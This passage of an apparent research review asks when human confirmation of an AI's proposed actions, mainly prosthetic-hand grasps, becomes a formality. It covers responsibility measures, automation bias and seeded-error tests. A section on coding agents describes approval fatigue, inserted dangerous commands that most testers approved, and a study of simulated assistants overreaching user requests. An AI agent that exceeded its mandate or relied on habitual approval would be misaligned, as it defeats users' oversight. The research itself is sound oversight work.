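H(Z|Y) = −0.98 × log₂(0.98) − 0.02 × log₂(0.02/3) ≈ 0.17 bits

The user's share is 0.17/2, or about 9%. If the user accepts only 80% of the choices, about 1.04 bits remain and the share is 52%. The share reaches 100% when the user accepts 25%, because the AI's choice then doesn't help predict the final grasp. A user who never accepts has a share of 79%, because the AI's choice still rules out one grasp.

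Douer and Meyer call this share causal responsibility, which is not the same as blame. They applied the measure to a weapon that classifies possible targets for an operator. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, a rational operator's share was below 20%, even though the operator made every final decision. They conclude that putting a person in the loop does not guarantee that the person has much effect on the outcome.

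The share rises again when the operator and the designers disagree about which mistakes matter most. In one of the paper's examples, a large disagreement raised it from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. Similarly, a wearer who wants to leave a cup's handle free for a guest would depart from a prosthetic hand's choices more often if the hand was designed only for a secure grip.

### Why a larger share isn't always better

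The measure counts every departure from the AI's choice equally, whether or not there was a good reason for it. Suppose the AI is right in 98% of grasps and, when it is wrong, each of the other three grasps is equally likely to be the right one. Four users could then get these results:

| User | Share of influence | Final grasp is right | Wrong choices rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 98% | 0% |
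| Accepts 98% at random | 9% | 96% | 2% |
| Accepts 80% at random | 52% | 79% | 20% |
| Accepts every right choice and corrects every wrong one | 9% | 100% | 100% |

The user with the largest share gets the worst results. The second and fourth users have the same share, but one rejects grasps at random while the other exercises about as much control as a user could be expected to. If the AI stopped making mistakes, the attentive user's share would fall to 0%, even if they still checked just as carefully.

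An experiment in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) gives a real example of harmful influence. Sixty students played quality inspectors and decided whether each rectangle they saw came from a group of longer, defective items or a group of shorter, intact ones. The two groups overlapped in length, and a red or green light showed an automatic system's conclusion.

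The researchers used a sensitivity score to measure how well people and systems told the two groups apart, where 0 means not at all. Half the students had an unaided sensitivity of 1.0, while the better of the two systems had 2.3. These students should have relied on that system almost completely, which would have given them a share of 12%, but their actual share was 46%. Their sensitivity with the system's help was only 2.0, so they would have done better by following the light without looking at the rectangles.

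The students were fairly good at judging how much they had contributed, unlike the people steering the dot. This may be because they could see the system's recommendation each time and learned at once whether their answer was right. Even so, their sense of their contribution depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed.

Douer and Meyer's model assumes that no noise enters between the user's decision and the outcome, so it attributes all the remaining uncertainty to the user. Suppose the wearer of a prosthesis means to accept every grasp the AI chooses, but the electrodes misread 2% of the contractions as requests for another grasp, with each of the other grasps equally likely. The wearer's share would be 9%, all of it due to faulty readings. Researchers would have to record what the wearer meant to do as well as what the hand did.

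The calculation also assumes that the user and the device behave consistently over time. A wearer's behavior changes while they are still learning to use the device, or as they tire during the day. Researchers can calculate the share separately for shorter periods, but each period then contains fewer grasps.

Finally, the measure can fail to distinguish a confirmation from a veto. In the weapon example, an operator who has to approve each attack gets the same share as one who can only abort it, because the model does not include time. With muscle signals, though, a missed veto does more harm than a missed confirmation.

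### Judging a single confirmation

The share is an average over many grasps, so it can't show how much a wearer contributed to one spill. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) offers two other measures for single events. One estimates how much of the user's view of the situation came from their own observations and how much came from the system. This measure is hard to apply because researchers can usually see what someone did but not what they believed.

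The other asks how reasonable the action was, given the information the user had. It compares the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best one available:

reasonableness = e^(value of chosen action) / e^(value of best action)

The best action scores 1, and worse ones score closer to 0. Suppose a prosthetic hand proposes to pick up a full cup of tea from above, and its display shows a picture of the grasp. If rejecting the grasp has a value of 0 and accepting it a value of −3, then accepting scores e⁻³, or about 0.05. If the display shows only the word "cup", the wearer has no reason to expect a spill. Accepting may then be the best action on the available information and score 1, even though the tea spills.

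This score distinguishes a careless confirmation from an uninformed one, which neither the spill nor the user's share can do. But someone has to assign values to the outcomes, and the score depends heavily on their scale. Doubling both values in the example would lower the score from 0.05 to about 0.002, even though the situation is the same. The score is therefore more useful for comparing confirmations on one agreed scale than for deciding how careless a particular wearer was.

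### Which measures belong together?

Researchers evaluating a device that asks for confirmation need at least a rating of how much control users feel, an estimate of how much influence they have, and a test of whether they can tell wrong proposals from right ones. The sensitivity score from the inspection experiment would suit the third. A wearer who rejected 87% of wrong grasps and 13% of right ones would score about 2.3, as the better system did with the rectangles, while someone who rejected 20% of both would score 0, regardless of their share of influence.

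The catch rate (the share of the AI's wrong proposals that the user rejects) isn't enough by itself to measure control, because a user could reach 100% by rejecting everything. Researchers also need enough wrong proposals to measure the catch rate. If the AI is wrong in 2% of grasps, 1,000 grasps contain only about 20 mistakes, so researchers may have to insert harmless errors.

Researchers should judge whether a grasp is wrong by what the wearer wants. If they decide in advance that a cup should be held by its handle, they will count a wearer who leaves the handle free for a guest as making a mistake. Asking wearers how they want to hold the object before the hand proposes a grasp would avoid this, but it would also make them think about the grasp beforehand, which may make them more attentive than they would be at home.

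Task success can't replace these measures. In the example with four users, someone who accepts everything succeeds 98% of the time and someone who corrects every mistake succeeds 100%, an expected difference of one failure in 50 grasps. Success can also be low for reasons that have little to do with the user's judgement, as when the automatic Hannes hand chose grasps that were too wide for it.

Workload scores are also a poor substitute for measuring control, because confirming a proposal is easiest without looking at it. The Karlsruhe hand greatly reduced physical demand, which is a benefit but doesn't show whether users checked the proposals. High workload doesn't show good control either. In Mouchoux and colleagues' experiment, people had less spare attention when a very inaccurate controller kept undoing their corrections.

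Ratings and sensitivity scores are most informative when one is high and the other is low. A wearer who feels in control but has a sensitivity near 0 would accept a wrong grasp about as readily as a right one, probably without knowing it. Wearers who catch nearly every mistake may still stop wearing the hand if they feel little control over it.

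## When does confirmation become a formality?

A confirmation is a formality if the user would give it about as readily when the AI's choice was wrong as when it was right. A wearer who confirms by tensing a muscle may accept 50 good grasps in a row because they looked at each one, or because they always tense the muscle when the display lights up. An observer can tell which only when the hand proposes a bad grasp.

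Wearers may confirm a wrong grasp because they are careless, busy, short of time or unable to see the mistake, or because rejecting the grasp takes more effort than putting up with it. Nearly all the evidence on these causes comes from people checking software, documents or images, not from people wearing a prosthesis.

### Habit from repeated prompts

Coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a programmer's computer, often ask for permission dozens of times in one session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue," in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

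Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

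Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also doesn't report how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, so the testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they don't approve everything out of habit. Users see plans less often than commands and are more likely to have an opinion about a plan. Similarly, prosthesis wearers might object to a plan to grip a cup by the handle but approve a wrist angle without thinking about it.

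*Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. This would be a particular problem for a prosthetic hand that learns from its wearer. If the hand's software treats every confirmation as a preference for that grasp, a tired wearer who confirms poor grasps will train the hand to repeat them.

### Trust in a system that is rarely wrong

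Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

People miss an AI's errors partly because the errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. The students knew the percentage in advance, so surprise can't explain the result. People who expect few targets tend to answer "no" more often.

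Two experiments with AI agents fit this pattern. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people to approve or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, and participants denied about 60% of these while allowing 94.1% of the necessary ones. In Anthropic's experiment, where a session contained a single dangerous command, people caught a far smaller share. The experiments differ in many other ways, though, and participants may have welcomed some of the actions that Yan counted as errors. For example, most let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but few let it announce their travels publicly.

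If the same is true of prostheses, wearers will be less likely to catch each remaining mistake as the AI improves. Suppose a hand that proposed 10 bad grasps a day now proposes two, and its wearer catches 20% of them instead of 60%. Fewer bad grasps get through, 1.6 a day instead of 4, so the wearer is better off even though their confirmation has become more of a formality.

Good early experiences don't always produce trust. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven. Their general attitude to AI mattered more, and people who viewed AI favourably overlooked more errors.

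People can also trust an AI too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public identified something themselves before an AI advised them. They followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and in both samples they rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Answering first may have protected them from following wrong advice.

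### A second task and too little time

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the older research, much of it on aviation. They found that people become complacent about an automatic system when other tasks compete for their attention. Experts became complacent as well as beginners, and practice alone did not overcome it. They also divided the errors that come from automation bias into omission errors, in which people fail to act because the system gave no warning, and commission errors, in which people follow a wrong recommendation. Confirming a bad grasp is a commission error, while failing to veto one is closer to an omission error.

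People wearing a prosthesis are almost always doing something else too, such as talking. A laboratory test in which participants sit at a table and only grasp objects will therefore probably overestimate how well they check the AI's choices at home.

The evidence on time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on how pathologists use AI, notes that earlier results conflict and may depend on the task. Users can't check a proposal that disappears too quickly, but having enough time doesn't guarantee careful checking. Beck and colleagues' participants spent nearly a minute on each figure and still missed many mistakes.

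### Mistakes the user cannot see

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used an AI agent to complete six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had an obvious defect that made it fail an automatic check. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but did not meet all the requirements. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

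Participants found and fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing their results from the first. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

A prosthetic hand that displays only the word "cup" creates the same situation, since the word can be right when the grasp is wrong.

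Showing people more information does not always keep confirmation from becoming a formality. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that spelled out a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

Users also need to understand what they see. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study corrected 82% of figures with a wrong digit, but only 31% of those that were wrong under the rules for counting emissions. Similarly, a wearer may notice that the hand has misidentified a key as a cup, but not that it has selected the wrong grip for a key.

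### When rejecting costs more than a poor grasp

In a study by Beck and colleagues, half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect. The other half also had to enter the correct figure, and they rejected fewer figures. This group let more errors through but also changed fewer correct figures, so its overall accuracy was no lower. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference.

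On a prosthesis, rejecting a grasp often takes more effort than accepting it. If accepting takes one contraction, while rejecting takes a shake of the arm and four more seconds, a sensible wearer will accept a clumsy grasp that adds only two seconds. After a month of such choices, they may no longer check the proposed grasp. Rejecting takes even more effort if the controller undoes corrections, as it did under two of the rules that Mouchoux and colleagues tested.

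In this case the wearer has noticed the mistake and decided to accept it. Their muscle signals would look the same if they had noticed nothing, or if they had simply left things as they were, as many of Collier and colleagues' participants may have done with the dial. Researchers therefore have to ask the wearer which it was.

### What carries over to a device someone wears

Wearers will probably do better than these participants, because they know what they want to do with the cup and will be the ones who get wet if it spills. A *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knew little about it. All four that found no bias used experts doing work like their own. Three of the nine did too, but their evidence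 of bias was much weaker. Wearers may still show some bias, since Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts too.

A wearer also learns about most bad grasps almost at once. They see the cup tilt or feel its weight pull on the socket, while someone who approves faulty code may not find out for months. This gives the wearer many chances to learn which proposals tend to go wrong. However, this feedback comes only after they have confirmed the grasp, which matters little with a sponge but can mean a burn with hot tea.

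An obvious error may make people more careful only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after an obvious one, but in 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. These numbers are small, and only six people contributed to the second figure. If prosthesis wearers behave similarly, dropping a fork will make them check the AI's next proposal closely, but not the one after.

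Some bad grasps also feel fine, so feeling the grasp reveals little about these silent defects. The hand may securely hold a glass that the wearer is about to give to a guest, but with its fingers over the rim. It may grip a phone hard enough to scratch it, or hold objects at an angle that strains the wearer's shoulder over several months.

### Two hundred grasps

Suppose a wearer makes 200 grasps a day, and the hand proposes the wrong grasp in 10 of them. Three wearers might respond like this:

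| Wearer | Proposals accepted | Wrong proposals caught | Right proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 190 |
| Rejects 5% without looking | 95% | 0.5 of 10 | 9.5 of 190 |
| Checks, but not perfectly | 95% | 6 of 10 | 3.8 of 190 |

The wearer who checks rejects 60% of the wrong proposals and 2% of the right ones, and so accepts 190.2 of the 200 on average, or about 95%. The wearer who rejects 5% of proposals without looking accepts almost the same share, and the wearer who accepts everything is only five percentage points higher. But the wearer who checks catches 60% of the wrong proposals, while the one who rejects without looking catches 5% and the one who accepts everything catches none.

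An acceptance rate is therefore very weak evidence of whether people are checking. Even wearers who caught every error would accept 95% of this hand's proposals. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts is just as hard to interpret, since it would be about right if 3% of the commands deserved rejection but alarming if 15% did. The dangerous commands that Anthropic inserted are much better evidence of whether people check.

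### Sensitivity and bias

In signal detection theory, a user may miss a wrong proposal because it looks fine or because their threshold for rejecting proposals is high. Each proposal looks wrong to the user to some degree, and the user rejects it if it looks worse than the threshold. Wrong proposals look worse on average, but the impressions overlap, so a good grasp sometimes looks odd and a bad one sometimes looks fine.

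*Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong proposals make. *Bias*, written c, describes where the user has set the threshold. Researchers calculate both from two rates:

d′ = z(share of wrong proposals rejected) − z(share of right proposals rejected)

c = −½ × [z(share of wrong proposals rejected) + z(share of right proposals rejected)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 2% becomes −2.05. For the wearer who checks:

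d′ = 0.25 − (−2.05) = 2.3

c = −½ × (0.25 − 2.05) = 0.9

A positive c means the wearer leans towards accepting. With the same sensitivity and a c of 0, they would catch nearly nine of the 10 wrong proposals but also reject about 24 right ones a day. The wearer who rejects 5% without looking has a d′ of 0, so changing their threshold would not help.

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If rejecting a good grasp is as bad as accepting a wrong one, a wearer with a sensitivity of 2.3 does best with a c of about 1.3. They catch only four or five of the wrong proposals and reject one or two right ones. If accepting a wrong grasp is ten times as bad, the best c is about 0.3, and they catch eight wrong proposals but reject 14 or 15 right ones. A thoughtful wearer would therefore accept proposals readily when picking up sponges and be much more suspicious when picking up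 tea, while someone who confirms as a formality would treat both alike.

The formula fails for the wearer who accepts everything, because z has no finite value at 0%. A common remedy adds half a rejection to each count and one proposal to each total. With 190 right proposals and only 10 wrong ones, this gives the wearer a sensitivity of about 1.1, purely because the two totals differ. Researchers should therefore report the rejection rates for right and wrong proposals alongside the sensitivity score.

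### How to test for a formality

To calculate a catch rate, researchers need to know which proposals were wrong. They can ask the wearer afterwards, but wearers can't report mistakes they never noticed. Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting harmless wrong proposals, called seeded errors.

A wearer who catches 60% of seeded errors, each independently of the others, would miss five in a row only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01), while one who catches 5% would do so 77% of the time. As few as five straight misses are therefore strong evidence against a catch rate of 60%. They don't show that the wearer catches nothing, since a wearer who catches 30% would also miss all five about 17% of the time.

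The calculation is also valid only if the errors are independent. If all five involve too much force and the display doesn't show force, the wearer will miss all of them for the same reason. The test then reveals a fault in the display. Researchers should use several kinds of error and report a catch rate for each.

A more precise estimate takes longer. With two seeded errors a day for 30 days, researchers could estimate a catch rate of 60% to within about 12 percentage points. But the wearer may change during those 30 days, for example by becoming more used to the hand.

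Seeded errors also have to look like real ones. Airport security staff face a similar test, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* lists ways these pictures can look artificial, such as a weapon that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe. A suggestion to lift a mug by its base would look just as artificial to the user of a prosthetic hand. Replaying mistakes the hand's software has actually made would be more realistic.

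Testing may itself change how people check. In a second experiment, Epping and colleagues had 290 people on a crowdsourcing platform sort cell images, some of which came with feedback. Cancerous cells made up either 20% or 50% of the images with feedback, and always 20% of the rest. When the share was 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the images without feedback and raised more false alarms. Two seeded errors among 200 grasps would change the overall error rate much less, but wearers who have just failed a test may still be more careful for a while.

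Response times are easier to collect. A wearer who looks at the AI's proposed grasps should take longer to confirm one for an unfamiliar bottle than for the cup they use every morning. If the muscle contraction that confirms the grasp always comes after the same short delay, the wearer may not be looking. If it comes before the display has shown the grasp, they can't have checked it.

Response times can also mislead. In Beck and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones, yet they corrected most of the simple errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, but the longer time included fixing the code. For a prosthesis, the useful measure is the time until the wearer first accepts or rejects the proposal.

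Researchers can also check whether wearers reject more proposals when the AI makes more real mistakes. Suppose the camera works poorly in dim light, so the hand proposes more wrong grasps in the evening. A wearer who checks the proposals will reject more of them then. This test requires no seeded errors, but it provides weaker evidence, because a tired wearer may also become impatient in the evening and reject more good grasps.

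### Safety, consent and trust

A seeded error must be harmless even if the wearer accepts it. In Anthropic's experiment, approving the dangerous command did not run it. A prosthetic hand could similarly cancel the seeded grasp after the wearer confirms it, then form the right one. This would delay the wearer by a second or two. But if the hand corrects every seeded error, the wearer may come to believe that it will also correct a real one.

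A wearer has good reason to check the AI's choice less carefully when picking up a sponge than when picking up a cup of hot tea. Testing only with light, unbreakable objects would be safer, but it would provide little evidence of how carefully the wearer checks with hot tea. A clinic could fill the cup with cold water instead, but the wearer would know it was cold and might also check less carefully.

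Testing wearers with occasional wrong proposals makes consent awkward, because a test loses its value if the wearer knows when it is coming. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Wearers could likewise agree to the tests in advance without being told when they will happen. They would need a way to switch the tests off, for example before cooking or carrying a child. They should also know who will see the results, since a manufacturer could blame them for an accident by pointing to how few wrong proposals they caught.

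Wearers are also likely to react differently from paid testers. They depend on the hand in daily life, and some may dislike that it sometimes proposes wrong actions on purpose. They may start to doubt good proposals. Worse, they may mistake a real error for a test and assume that the hand will cancel it. Telling the wearer immediately after each seeded error would reduce this confusion. Short test periods, after which the hand makes no deliberate mistakes, may also be easier to accept than permanent testing.

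### Quick confirmation as a skill

Some people would object that this is too suspicious of practised users. Someone who has used a prosthetic hand for two years may confirm a grasp in a fraction of a second because they can see at a glance that it is right. Having to stop and think would make the hand slower and more tiring to use, and possibly no safer.

Accepting proposals without much checking can also be justified. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to people taking advice from an AI, finds that accepting advice freely can help even those who are poor at spotting errors, provided the AI is more accurate than they are. Likewise, with the 200 grasps, if rejecting a good grasp is as bad as accepting a wrong one, a wearer with a sensitivity of 0.5 does best by accepting almost every proposal.

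This is a good reason not to blame such a wearer, but their confirmation still isn't a check on the AI's choice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at questions on which an AI model had low confidence, where human judgement should help most. Seeing the model's answers helped people when the model was right, but brought no meaningful gain when it was wrong. If a wearer's confirmation has the same weakness, the hand would work almost as well without it.

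The objection is right that speed and habit don't make a confirmation a formality. The definition only asks whether the user would confirm a wrong choice as readily, and a skilled user wouldn't. Skilled and inattentive wearers may confirm equally quickly for weeks, but they should differ in several ways that researchers could test:

| Test | Skilled wearer | Inattentive wearer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors of a familiar kind | Catches most, even when confirming quickly | Catches few |
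| An unfamiliar or fragile object | Slows down | Confirms as quickly as usual |
| Talking while grasping | Still catches most familiar errors | Catches few with or without the conversation |
| Months of use | Catch rate rises or stays high | Catch rate falls or stays low |

Asking wearers whether they pay attention would be less reliable, given how confident people were about code with silent defects. Wearers' answers may still help if researchers compare each person only with themselves. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants rated their checking as more thorough on tasks where they caught a silent defect, though their confidence was about the same. Activity is also poor evidence of attention. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they resolved a silent defect, compared with 43% when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking.

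A software update that changes which mistakes the hand makes would be a particularly good time to test whether wearers check its choices before confirming them. Skilled wearers have learned where to look for the old mistakes, so their catch rate would probably drop after the update and recover as they learned the new ones. Wearers who confirm everything catch no mistakes and would respond just as they did before the update.

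## Should the confirmation step be kept, moved or removed?

If a wearer approves nearly every grasp without looking, the confirmation takes effort and gives very little protection. Shi, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Biosignals-Free Autonomous Prosthetic Hand Control via Imitation Learning*, want to remove it because, they argue, producing a muscle signal for every operation is physically and mentally demanding, and the signals are unreliable. Their prosthetic hand doesn't read muscle signals. The wearer brings it near an object and waits, and software decides when to close the fingers, how to shape them and how hard to squeeze.

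### A hand that decides when to close

The software learned by imitating a person. One able-bodied volunteer wore the prosthesis on the right arm and controlled its fingers by moving the bare left hand in front of a camera. The volunteer picked up, held and put down seven objects 20 times each, while a second camera on the prosthesis's wrist filmed the object and sensors recorded the finger positions and fingertip forces. A neural network learned from these 140 demonstrations to predict the next finger movements from the current picture and the latest sensor readings. It keeps the fingers open during the reach, closes them around the object and opens them when the object comes close to the table.

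Nine other able-bodied people and one man with a limb difference tried the hand on 25 objects, 18 of them new to the network. They completed the sequence from reaching to letting go in about 90% of trials. Shi and colleagues attribute only 10 of the 238 failures to user error, such as lifting too early. In 152 failures the grip became unstable after the object had left the table, and in 52 the hand didn't open to release the object. The wearer had no command for opening the hand. Shi and colleagues plan to add an override that switches instantly to manual control.

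All the demonstrations took place at a white table. For *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping*, the group simulated more varied training data. Software worked out feasible grasps for 200 scanned household objects and moved a virtual hand towards them in 10 virtual rooms, along wrist paths recorded from people. It kept 2,000 attempts in which the object stayed in the hand. A network trained on these attempts then controlled the real hand without training on real grasps.

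Twelve able-bodied people compared it with the older network in 1,800 trials, 900 with each, using five objects in three settings:

| Setting | Older network, successful grasps | New network, successful grasps |
|---|---|---|
| Brown table | 98% | 90% |
| White table | 99% | 92% |
| Yellow table | 0% | 95% |
| All three | 66% | 92% |

At the yellow table, the older network closed the hand before the participant started to reach in all 300 trials. The new network did this once. In its other failures, the object slipped (32 times), the fingers never closed (25), or the hand pushed the object away (8) or was badly positioned (3).

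These results show that a hand can time a grasp well when its wearer wants one. But a recorded voice told participants when to hold still and when to grasp, so they always wanted the object in front of them. Nobody reached past a cup to get the salt or touched a glass only to push it aside. A hand that grasps automatically is most likely to go against its wearer's wishes in situations like these.

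Neither paper measured how much effort users saved, although saving effort is the main argument for removing the signal. The Karlsruhe hand made grasping much less demanding and still required confirmation, so much of the effort can be removed without removing the confirmation. The 2026 test also included no amputees. The researchers justify this by citing earlier evidence that the method works about equally well with and without limb loss, but in their own earlier study that evidence came from one man.

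*HannesImitation* argues for removal on different grounds, saying that a signal at the start or end of a grasp interrupts the natural flow of the movement. Its network controls the wrist as well as the fingers. It learned from 450 demonstrations at a table, at a shelf and with another person handing over the object. The hand succeeded in 79.3% of 450 trials, though in only one of ten attempts to pick up a screwdriver from the table.

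The researchers also compared it with the earlier Hannes controller, which needs two muscle signals per grasp, on five objects that the new network had not seen:

| Task | No muscle signals | Two muscle signals |
|---|---|---|
| Object on a table | 68% | 92% |
| Object on a shelf | 74% | 80% |
| Object handed over by a person | 86% | 16% |

The comparison is rough because the earlier controller had trained on these five objects and only had to track the right object and choose the right wrist position to count as successful. It did badly in the handover because it couldn't tell the object from the body of the person holding it. A well-timed muscle signal from the user can't correct that vision error.

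### What can the wearer still decide?

Wearers who only position the hand still choose which object to approach. They can refuse a grasp by staying away or pulling back, and they let go by lowering the object to the table. These actions give them real influence, which is probably enough when the object is a sponge.

The wearer now has to express every intention through the same arm movement. The hand may grasp a glass when the wearer only meant to rest it nearby, or let go of a bowl the wearer is steadying on the table while stirring. The volunteer in the 2025 study always released objects at the table, so the network had no examples of passing a cup to a guest. The wearer also can't simply drop a cup that starts leaking in mid-air.

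Pulling back also works only until the fingers close, which took half a second in the simulated demonstrations. A real hand may be slower, but a wearer who did not expect it to close would have little time to react.

Automatic grasping therefore mainly lacks a way for the wearer to stop or reverse the grasp, which is one of the five conditions for a confirmation to count. Removing the confirmation doesn't require removing every other command, and the planned override would help. It would probably bring back a muscle signal or a button, but the wearer would need it only when something went wrong, not 200 times a day.

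### Feeling in control without giving commands

Shi and colleagues' hand responds to how the wearer moves and needs no deliberate signal. In *Control Without Control*, Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) call this implicit control, in which the robot acts by itself but adjusts to the user's natural behaviour. They think it can spare people effort and still let them feel in control, citing comments from people who tried two feeding robots.

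The feeding robot WAFFLE decides when to offer the next bite. The user wears glasses with a motion sensor and a microphone that picks up the vibrations of chewing and speech. The robot moves forward when the user seems ready and pauses when they are chewing or talking. Seventeen people, two of them with motor impairments, compared it with a robot that waited for them to open their mouths and one that offered food at fixed intervals.

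The other robot, CRAFTT, films the user's face for signs of discomfort and adjusts how fast it approaches and how close it comes. Twenty-six people without impairments compared it with a robot that did not adapt. They did not know which was which.

Most of the relevant comments (11 of 15 for WAFFLE and 13 of 15 for CRAFTT) described feeling in control when the robot seemed to respond to the user. Participants liked not having to ask for each bite, and some liked being able to talk without managing the robot. But a few preferred to signal by opening their mouth, because this was clear and deliberate. When WAFFLE failed to notice chewing, one participant had to keep watching it, which also took effort. The comments are modest evidence, since only one person coded each study's comments and some of the researchers had helped build the robots.

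One objection is that people may feel in control of a robot they can't influence. WAFFLE users could influence at least the timing, because the robot usually waited if they kept chewing. It is harder to tell how much control CRAFTT users had. One participant felt able to stop the robot by reacting to it, but Gupta and colleagues describe a system that changes its speed and final distance, and they don't describe an emergency stop, so someone who relied on a frown to stop the robot might only slow it down.

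Researchers could test the objection by secretly making the robot respond to a recording of someone else's face. If users felt just as much in control, their ratings would be weak evidence of how much influence they had. Wen and colleagues' experiment with the moving dot suggests this could happen, because participants felt more in control when a computer ignored many of their commands.

Natural behaviour is also a poor way to refuse an AI's choice. One WAFFLE participant noted that delaying the robot meant having to come up with a way to influence it. Gupta and colleagues accept that designers may want to combine implicit control with an explicit safety override. Such an override seems essential for a prosthetic hand, because a wearer's arm can slow down near a cup for many reasons besides wanting to pick it up.

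### What people with disabilities prefer

*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) tested whether users want as much automation as possible, as engineers often assume. Ten people with mobility impairments ate fruit from a fork held by a robot arm. In the low-autonomy version, users chose how the robot pierced the fruit, and when and at what angle it offered the fruit to them. In the partly automatic versions, the robot made one of these three decisions itself. The researchers also showed participants the kinds of errors automation could introduce.

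Participants had no clear preference for the partly automatic versions. Another eight people watched videos of the robot online. Their answers weakly suggested that people may prefer the least automation when they expect frequent errors, but the differences were not statistically significant. The study had too few participants to show that people like both versions equally, but it shows that sparing them a decision is not necessarily an improvement.

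Participants preferred voice commands when eating alone, but rated a screen and button more highly when eating with others. Similarly, having to approve a prosthesis's choices aloud might be fine when the user is alone but annoying at a dinner party, where a silent muscle contraction would interrupt less.

Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries in favour of manual control, but its results need careful interpretation. The study, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010), randomly divided ten people into two groups, who used a robot arm to fetch six objects from two shelves. One group steered the gripper in every direction themselves. The other clicked on an object on a screen, and the arm fetched it. The automatic arm was more efficient and consistent, but its users were no more satisfied.

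*Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) concludes that the participants wanted manual control even though it took more effort. But each person used either the manual or the automatic version, so nobody chose between them. The automatic group gave up only the steering and still decided which object to fetch. The result suggests that less effort may not mean more satisfaction, but it doesn't show that people want to confirm every grasp.

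*Cyber Human Interaction* also reports that satisfaction hardly depended on performance among people who steered the arm themselves, but fell sharply with the robot's errors among those who used the automatic version. People may forgive their own mistakes more easily than a machine's. If so, asking wearers for confirmation could make them more tolerant of a bad grasp, because they had approved it, without making bad grasps less common.

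Use outside the laboratory suggests that control should be flexible. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025) describes a robot that helped five people with motor impairments and a community researcher eat meals in places such as a cafeteria and an office. One community researcher also used it at home for 10 meals over five days. Unexpected situations were inevitable, but users could overcome them by varying how much the robot did by itself. Ten meals are far too few to show whether people would still use such controls after a year.

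None of these people were choosing a grip for a prosthetic hand. Someone fed by a robot may be unable to eat independently without it, whereas many people with one prosthetic hand can use their other hand. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people who could do a task themselves may be less tolerant of a robot's errors. If so, prosthesis wearers might want more control than users of feeding robots, or they might take the prosthesis off.

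### Asking less often

Besides requiring confirmation for every grasp or for none, designers can ask users to confirm only some grasps, let them decide certain things beforehand, or move their signal to a different point in the grasp.

A prosthetic hand could require confirmation only when its software has low confidence in its choice. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) applies a related rule to a robot arm, which starts to help only once it has predicted the user's goal with enough confidence. Until then, the user steers the arm and is not asked to confirm anything.

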